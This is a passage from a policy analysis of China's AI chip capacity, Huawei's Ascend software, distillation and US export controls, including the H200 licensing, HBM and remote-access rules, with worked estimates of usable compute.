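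Other averages put China closer. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from 10–15 per cent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 per cent. Tests of specific skills can show a much larger gap. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a British and American government test of whether models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall and the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent.

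All these figures compare released models. 机器之心 describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November, the last of them well ahead of Fable 5.2. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, but the lag behind the best American system could easily be longer than three months. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months.

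### Why a strong model says little about domestic chips

Kimi's performance is poor evidence about Huawei's Ascend chips, because Moonshot, which develops Kimi, appears to do its main training on Nvidia chips. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90 per cent were trained on Western hardware. Chinese labs also rent Nvidia chips abroad, which a count of chips inside China would miss.

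Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, further weakens the inference from chip counts to capability. Suppose a model learning by trial and error solves a hard problem once in 200 attempts. Its developer has to generate about 200 answers to get one worth learning from. A developer who copies a correct answer from a stronger model needs only one, because the other company already did the search on its own chips. The student model can then perform well above the level expected from its developer's compute.

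tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate China's homegrown capability from what it gets from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training exercises, espionage and the use of American models in research. They want to know how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A forecaster interested in domestic chips needs the same separation, since a lab could lose access to some of these sources.

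It is uncertain how much Chinese labs gain from distillation, and their use of it does not show that they lack ability of their own. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far as Kimi, but it would be wrong to infer from this that Amazon has less usable compute than Moonshot, Kimi's developer.

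A forecaster can learn little about how well China's domestic chips work for training from a strong Chinese model alone, because Nvidia chips and distillation could also explain it. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose China would have an 80 per cent chance of producing such a model if its chips worked well and a 70 per cent chance if they did not. A forecaster who began with even odds that the chips worked well should raise them only to 53 per cent. Now suppose a lab instead documented a large training run on domestic chips, which had a 60 per cent chance of happening if the chips worked well and a 10 per cent chance if they did not. The same forecaster should then move from even odds to 86 per cent. LongCat-2.0 is therefore stronger evidence about Ascend than the higher-ranked Kimi, even though Meituan has not named the chip.

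### What to collect in place of a chip count

| Measurement | Why a forecaster needs it |
|---|---|
| Chips by type, location and owner, with memory bandwidth | Separates domestic chips from imported and rented ones |
| Share of chip-hours with a job running | Corrects for idle chips without confusing them with a low MFU |
| Largest cluster that has completed a training run, and the run's total operations | Shows what one lab can train, which a national total does not |
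| Tokens per second, active weights, number of chips and number format for that run | Allows one counting rule for every company |
| Elapsed time, including failures and restarts | Shows how much of the run advanced the work |
| Tokens per chip for the same model on Ascend and Nvidia, at the same speed per user | Gives the inference factor directly |
| Engineers and months needed to port a new model | Captures delays that MFU leaves out |
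| Split of compute among training, experiments and inference | Determines how much weight each software factor gets |
| Chips used at each stage of training, and data taken from other companies' models | Shows how much of the model's strength came from domestic compute |

Outsiders could already measure the inference factor with DeepSeek's published serving code. Companies would have to supply the data for most of the other factors. Anthropic set a precedent with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures on how the company allocates its compute. Chinese labs have less reason to be open, especially about rented or smuggled chips.

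The most useful new number for a forecaster would be the total chip-hours used to train LongCat-2.0, along with the type of chip. Meituan has already published the model's size and training data, so this disclosure would replace the rough estimate of 16 per cent with a reliable figure for a large Chinese training run that accounts for time lost to failures.

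## What the evidence means for export controls

US export controls limit China's access to chips, memory and chipmaking equipment, but barely restrict the software that runs AI models. Hardware is probably the right target, since its supply affects China's usable compute far more than the software gap does. The main dispute is over whether to sell China some Nvidia chips so that its developers stay on CUDA. Large sales would give China more computing power than it could lose from slower progress at Huawei. In 2026, China also allowed in only a small share of the chips the US had approved for sale.

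### The US rules in December 2026

A data-centre chip needs a US licence for sale to China if its total processing performance, the peak-speed score used in export law, is 4,800 or more. Some slower chips also need one if their performance is high for their size. Under the January 2026 rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, officials judge an application case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. They presume denial if the chip reaches either limit.

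| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Sale to a user in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 | Below both limits, but see below |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia GB300 | at least 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumed denial |

The exporter also has to show that the sale won't delay American orders, and its shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of its shipments to users in the United States. The product must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia can't use this route for a new chip slowed down for China. Nvidia also made the H20 for the Chinese market, so a cap of half its American sales would allow almost no shipments to China. The US government also takes a 25 per cent fee on H200 and MI325X sales,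 which JD Supra traces to an announcement by President Trump in December 2025.

Chinese companies can't avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirms that the requirement depends on where a company is headquartered.

Chinese companies could rent advanced chips more easily until 19 November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will give Chinese-headquartered companies a "significant" amount of computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million, in one data centre or a group linked to work as one. That equals about 760 H100s, which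 at an MFU of 40 per cent would perform 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, roughly a quarter of what LongCat-2.0 needed.

Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It also adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has an American parent company. Officials see a high risk that buyers in these countries will pass the chips on.

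The controls on memory and equipment rest largely on a December 2024 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. It covers HBM that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its package. A recent HBM3E stack moves about 1,200 gigabytes per second from roughly 120 square millimetres, or about 10 per square millimetre, five times the limit. The rule also added 24 types of chipmaking equipment to the controls and extended some controls to tools that foreign companies make with American technology.

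Chinese chip designers also have trouble using foreign factories. Factories outside China must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to do so when the designer or its parent company is in a restricted country.

US officials have also tried to discourage the use of Huawei's chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that Huawei had probably broken US export rules by using American technology to design or make the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Anyone who bought or used the chips without a licence therefore risked penalties. China's commerce ministry replied that companies that enforced the warning might break Chinese law. The warning has not stopped Chinese buyers, but it may have deterred foreign ones, which would leave Huawei with fewer outside developers to find bugs in its software.

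### Equal ratings and unequal software

Suppose chips A and B can both perform 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives each a score of 16,000 under the export rules. Chip A trains models at a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 40 per cent, while chip B, whose software is less mature, reaches 28 per cent. Ten thousand A chips would deliver 4.0 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in training and ten thousand B chips would deliver 2.8 × 10¹⁸, yet the rules treat the two chips alike.

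The rules can rank chips in the wrong order. If the maker of B raised the chip's rated speed to 1,375 trillion operations per second, B would score 22,000 and face a presumption of denial. B would still do slightly less training work than A, which officials would consider case by case.

A limit on measured performance would have worse problems than a limit on rated speed. As the hundredfold gain on AMD's MI355X showed, a test result can go out of date within weeks. A chipmaker could also submit slow software for the test and release the fast version after the chips had arrived. Rated speed is a poor estimate of a chip's current performance, but it is an upper limit on what better software could achieve later. Since a buyer may use the chip for years, rated speed is the safer measure to regulate.

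The January rule requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment. The rule names only hardware specifications: processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips.

Software matters more when officials ask how much an exported chip would add to those China already makes. An H200's rated 16-bit speed is 1.3 times that of an Ascend 910C, but with a training factor of 0.7 for the Ascend, the H200 does about 1.9 times as much training work. Officials who compare only rated speeds will therefore underestimate what the buyer gains.

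### The argument for keeping China on CUDA

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, has long argued that restrictions hand the Chinese market to Huawei. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, and Howard Lutnick, as commerce secretary, took up the argument. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers addicted to American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, made a milder version of the argument when the H200 rule came out, saying in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

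The mechanism is plausible because developers tune their code for the chips they have, and every kernel they write for Nvidia makes switching to other chips harder. Huawei also loses demanding customers who would expose the faults in its CANN software. Epoch AI attributes much of Nvidia's own lead to the same mechanism.

McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations opposes the sales, and Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also favour strict controls. On this view, chips are what China lacks, and a lab that receives an H200 can use it at once. Beijing will support Huawei whatever Washington sells, so the United States would give up its hardware advantage without making China dependent on American chips in the long run.

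Much of the disagreement is about whether an Nvidia chip replaces a Huawei Ascend or adds to China's chip supply. While Huawei can't fill its orders, Nvidia chips mostly add to the supply. If ByteDance received 10,000 H200s and bought fewer Ascends, another company would probably buy those Ascends, and Huawei's sales would stay the same.

Supporters of sales can reasonably reply that sales figures are a poor guide to who improves the software. A telecoms company that runs a standard model on 10,000 Ascends may contribute almost nothing to CANN, while a few dozen engineers at DeepSeek have contributed a great deal. If access to Nvidia chips kept those engineers working on CUDA, Huawei's software could stagnate even if Huawei sold every chip it made. The case for selling therefore depends on what a handful of labs choose to use, and on whether the Chinese government lets them choose.

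### What Chinese buyers and regulators did

The Chinese government tried to influence which chips the labs used. Officials reportedly encouraged DeepSeek to move to Ascend chips after it released R1 in January 2025, when Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China. The US government stopped H20 sales in April and allowed them again that summer. Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip.

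Beijing then restricted purchases more directly. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. Publicly funded data centres already faced a 50 per cent quota for domestic chips. In November, Reuters reported that the government had barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any they had installed.

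The H200 was a better test of the argument for sales, because it is over six times as fast as the H20 on paper and Chinese labs wanted it. When Washington opened the door in January 2026, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted Sacks's complaint that China was "rejecting" the chip. Beijing had kept Chinese companies from buying it as part of its drive for self-sufficiency, according to Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*

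Licence records for AI chip sales to China became public through the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies applied to ship more than 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the Commerce Department approved only 879,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Counted as H200s, the approved chips would have matched Huawei's expected output for 2026.

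Few of the more than 879,000 AI chips approved for China arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records label them "Approved, not shipped". AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal". Reuters later found that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Even if ten companies had each obtained that many, the total would be about 11 per cent of the number approved.

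McGuire objected that over 30 per cent of the chips "sent to China" went to companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD account for 31 per cent of the approvals, but approved chips have not necessarily been delivered.

Beijing softened its position in July, when it planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, buy limited numbers of H200s if they explained why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Analysts quoted by Feng saw this as a way to relieve a shortage of training chips while Chinese chipmakers caught up. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. That condition is hard to reconcile with the American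 rule, which still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants the chips abroad.

The H200 trade with China may already be over. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping the chips there, but gave no reason in the statement Reuters quoted.

These events support one claim from each side. The number of applications and Beijing's concession on training show that Chinese labs still valued Nvidia hardware highly, as supporters of sales say. But Beijing allowed in enough chips to ease a bottleneck and too few to threaten Huawei. Washington can cap Nvidia's sales, but it can't make China dependent on CUDA if Beijing controls imports. The opponents' prediction that H200s would sharply raise China's capability remains untested because so few arrived.

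### How restrictions improve CANN

When a lab loses access to Nvidia chips, it moves some of its work to Ascend. Its engineers find missing operations, slow kernels and bugs, and Huawei fixes them or the lab publishes its own fixes. These fixes make porting easier for the next lab, which brings in more users and exposes more faults. DeepSeek's adaptation of V4 and its later release of Ascend tools fit this pattern well.

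It is hard to say how much American export controls caused Chinese AI work to shift to Huawei's Ascend chips. In the first half of 2026, when DeepSeek released V4 with support for Ascend, Washington was approving exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and Beijing was keeping them out. For those months, at least, Chinese policy did more than American policy to move work to Ascend. Huawei had also started CANN, its software for Ascend, four years before the first broad US controls on AI chips. But Chinese labs trained mostly on Western hardware up to 2024. Huawei had wanted leading labs as customers for years and got them only when Nvidia's supply became unreliable.

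The feedback also has a limited value, which makes it possible to compare the two sides' arguments in numbers. Withholding Nvidia chips costs China those chips, but it may raise the share of rated speed that China gets from its own. The two effects cancel out when:

**Nvidia chips withheld = domestic stock × rise in software factor caused by withholding them**

In the forecast above, China's Huawei chips amount to 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028 but do the work of 2.9 million because of the software discount. About the most favourable assumption for supporters of sales is that selling Nvidia chips would freeze this discount until then, while refusing to sell would remove it. Refusing would then give China an extra 0.7 million H100-equivalents of usable compute. Even so, selling more than about 700,000 H200s, each counted as one H100-equivalent, would leave China with more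 usable compute than refusing.

The 879,000 approvals exceed that figure, and the three million H200s in McGuire's scenario are more than four times as many. If refusing to sell would close only half the gap, the break-even point drops to 350,000. A smaller sale could in theory weaken China, but it would also be less likely to keep anyone on CUDA. Access to 50,000 H200s seems very unlikely to make DeepSeek abandon Ascend tools it has already built.

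The argument for sales becomes stronger if Huawei can produce many more chips. Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030 has a yearly output of about 15 million H100-equivalents. A stock of that size would lose about 2.9 million to the current discount, so keeping CANN immature would be worth nearly as much as three million H200s. A government therefore has more reason to care about CUDA if it expects its controls on memory and equipment to fail than if it expects them to hold.

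This calculation ignores the months a lab spends on porting. Including them would make Nvidia chips look more valuable to China, because existing code already runs on them. The calculation also leaves out Huawei's sales abroad, where a better CANN could win customers from Nvidia.

The rule on remote access will probably strengthen the feedback more than anything has so far, because it threatens Chinese labs' access to the Nvidia chips abroad on which they do much of their most advanced training. The 90-day period for existing services ends on 17 February 2027. If Moonshot or Alibaba moves its main pre-training to Ascend within a year of that date, the rule will be a more likely cause than any change Huawei made to its software. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of that firm's findings, reports that labs may instead train inside China and run inference abroad. They could still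 do that training on Nvidia chips already in the country.

Controls on memory and equipment reduce the number of Ascend chips, so fewer labs can get a cluster large enough to find the faults that appear only at scale. This limits the feedback Huawei gets from those labs. Blocking Nvidia's chips while letting Huawei buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) freely would be the worst combination for the United States, since it would give Huawei customers and the means to supply them.

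### Whether software can be controlled

US export rules cover some software. The December 2024 rule added three types of software tools for developing or producing chips, and Morrison Foerster notes that the remote-access control extends to software and technology associated with the restricted chips. But US control lists mostly define such software by its role in developing or producing the hardware, while CUDA's compilers and libraries help customers use finished chips. Nvidia still needs a licence to supply them to Huawei, which is on the Entity List, a blacklist that covers nearly everything under US export law. Huawei has little need for them, though, since CUDA programs don't run on its Ascend chips.

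Washington could write an export rule for CUDA, but it would come late, because anyone in China who owns an Nvidia chip already has a working copy that will keep running after a licence ends. Cutting off new versions would hurt most when a lab got a new generation of chips, which older versions of CUDA don't support, but the hardware rules already presume that licences for those chips will be denied. On the chips China already has, the loss would build up slowly as new models needed kernels that Nvidia no longer supplied, and Chinese engineers already write many of their own.

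A ban would also defeat the purpose of selling H200s. A developer who expected to lose CUDA would have every reason to start porting.

Nvidia's licence terms do little to reinforce export controls. They forbid users to decompile or reverse-engineer the output of its software tools in order to translate it for another company's chips. This ban targets translation layers, which convert a finished CUDA program's instructions as it runs. It does not stop developers from compiling their own source code for another platform, which is how Moore Threads' Musify works. The terms are also a private contract, so Nvidia would have to enforce them in court, probably in China. Translation layers matter little for Ascend chips anyway, because engineers have to retune each kernel.

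Open-source software is even harder to control. Export law generally treats software as published, and therefore outside the controls, once anyone may obtain and redistribute it. PyTorch, vLLM and Triton meet that description, as does TileLang, which Chinese researchers created. If an American company withdrew from one of these projects, Chinese developers would still have the existing code and could continue developing it themselves. Losing future improvements and the help of foreign reviewers would slow them somewhat, but American users would also lose Chinese improvements.

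Access to AI coding models may be the most useful form of software left to restrict, because Claude wrote some of the fastest training software for Ascend in the ForgeTrain experiments. But the rules have become less restrictive. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide licensing that the Commerce Department never enforced, created a category for the weights of advanced models. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule removes that category. Keeping it would not have been enough to restrict access, because a customer can have a model write kernels without possessing its weights. Anthropic can refuse Chinese customers, but GLM-5.2 has also written working training software for Ascend. Any delay from losing Claude would probably last months.

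Remote access is easier to regulate than a download, because the data centre has to keep supplying electricity and chips. The operator can see who pays and can cut a customer off, but it can't easily see what the customer's program is for. A cluster that ranks videos in the daytime could train a language model at night, and the exemption for recommendation systems gives companies such as ByteDance a legitimate reason to rent large clusters. A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s in each of several unconnected data centres. It could use them to serve users, but not for one large training run, which needs fast links between the chips.

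### Comparing the options

The table sets each policy against the factors that make up usable compute.

| Policy | Factor affected in China | How long the effect lasts | Cost to the exporting side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip performance | Number and peak throughput of imported chips | Years, if smuggling is low | Lost chip sales, and more users for Huawei |
| HBM and equipment controls | Number and peak throughput of domestic chips | Until China can make its own | Lost sales of memory and tools |
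| Managed sales of older chips | Raises the number of chips, may slow gains in Ascend's MFU | The chips last for years; dependence lasts as long as Beijing allows | None in revenue, but China gains compute |
| Limits on CUDA or shared software | MFU and porting time, first on Nvidia chips | Months | Developers leave CUDA |
| Limits on remote access | Number of rented chips | As long as operators comply | Lost cloud business |

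None of these policies directly lowers the efficiency of Ascends already in China, and a shortage of chips may raise it. If a control removed 20 per cent of a lab's chips and the lab responded by raising its MFU from 30 to 33 per cent, its usable compute would fall by only 12 per cent. Officials who judge a control by the number of chips it blocks will therefore somewhat overestimate its effect.

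Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have the largest effect on China's domestic production, because memory is Huawei's scarcest input. The cost to exporters is also modest for now, because memory is in short supply worldwide and Samsung and SK Hynix can sell most of what China would have bought to other customers. Equipment makers probably lose more from export controls, since China is one of their largest markets and a factory that buys Chinese tools may never switch back.

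H200 sales partly undo the memory controls. Each chip carries 141 gigabytes of HBM, so 879,000 of them would have brought about 124 million gigabytes into China. That is three quarters of the foreign memory Epoch AI thinks Huawei stockpiled before the controls. Huawei could not easily have put this memory in its Ascend chips, but Chinese labs could have used it.

Nvidia can currently afford to lose its Chinese sales. At an assumed $30,000 each, 879,000 chips would have brought in about $26 billion. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October, about twice as much as a year earlier, and expects $130 billion in the next quarter without any data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The argument that Nvidia needs Chinese sales to pay for its research is weak while the company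 earns this much elsewhere, but it could become stronger if demand for AI chips fell.

The cost of the cloud rule appeared sooner. AIAIAI.FYI reports that, by SemiAnalysis's count, customers or operators delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion in AI cloud business in the rule's first weeks. Some of that business may return once companies get licences, and other customers may rent the chips. China's loss could be substantial, because the overseas leasing that Everlyn and colleagues describe implies about two gigawatts in use. The rule is easy to reverse, but a lab that has spent six months moving to Ascend may not switch back.

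Smuggling could matter more than the exact performance limit. SemiAnalysis says that enough restricted Nvidia chips have reached China to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, that is roughly a million H100s, more than Huawei's expected 2026 output in H100-equivalents. If some are newer chips, which use more power, the total number would be lower, but each newer chip would provide more computing power. If the true figure is even half as large, inspectors who trace diverted chips would do more to limit China's usable compute than another adjustment to the 21,000 performance limit.

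How quickly controls take effect also matters. Samsung sent seven million HBM stacks to China just before the December 2024 controls took effect. On Epoch AI's assumptions, those stacks are enough for about 700,000 Ascend 910Cs, nearly half the number of chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026. The November rule took effect the day it was published, except for the 90 days allowed for existing services and a shorter period for shipments already on the way.
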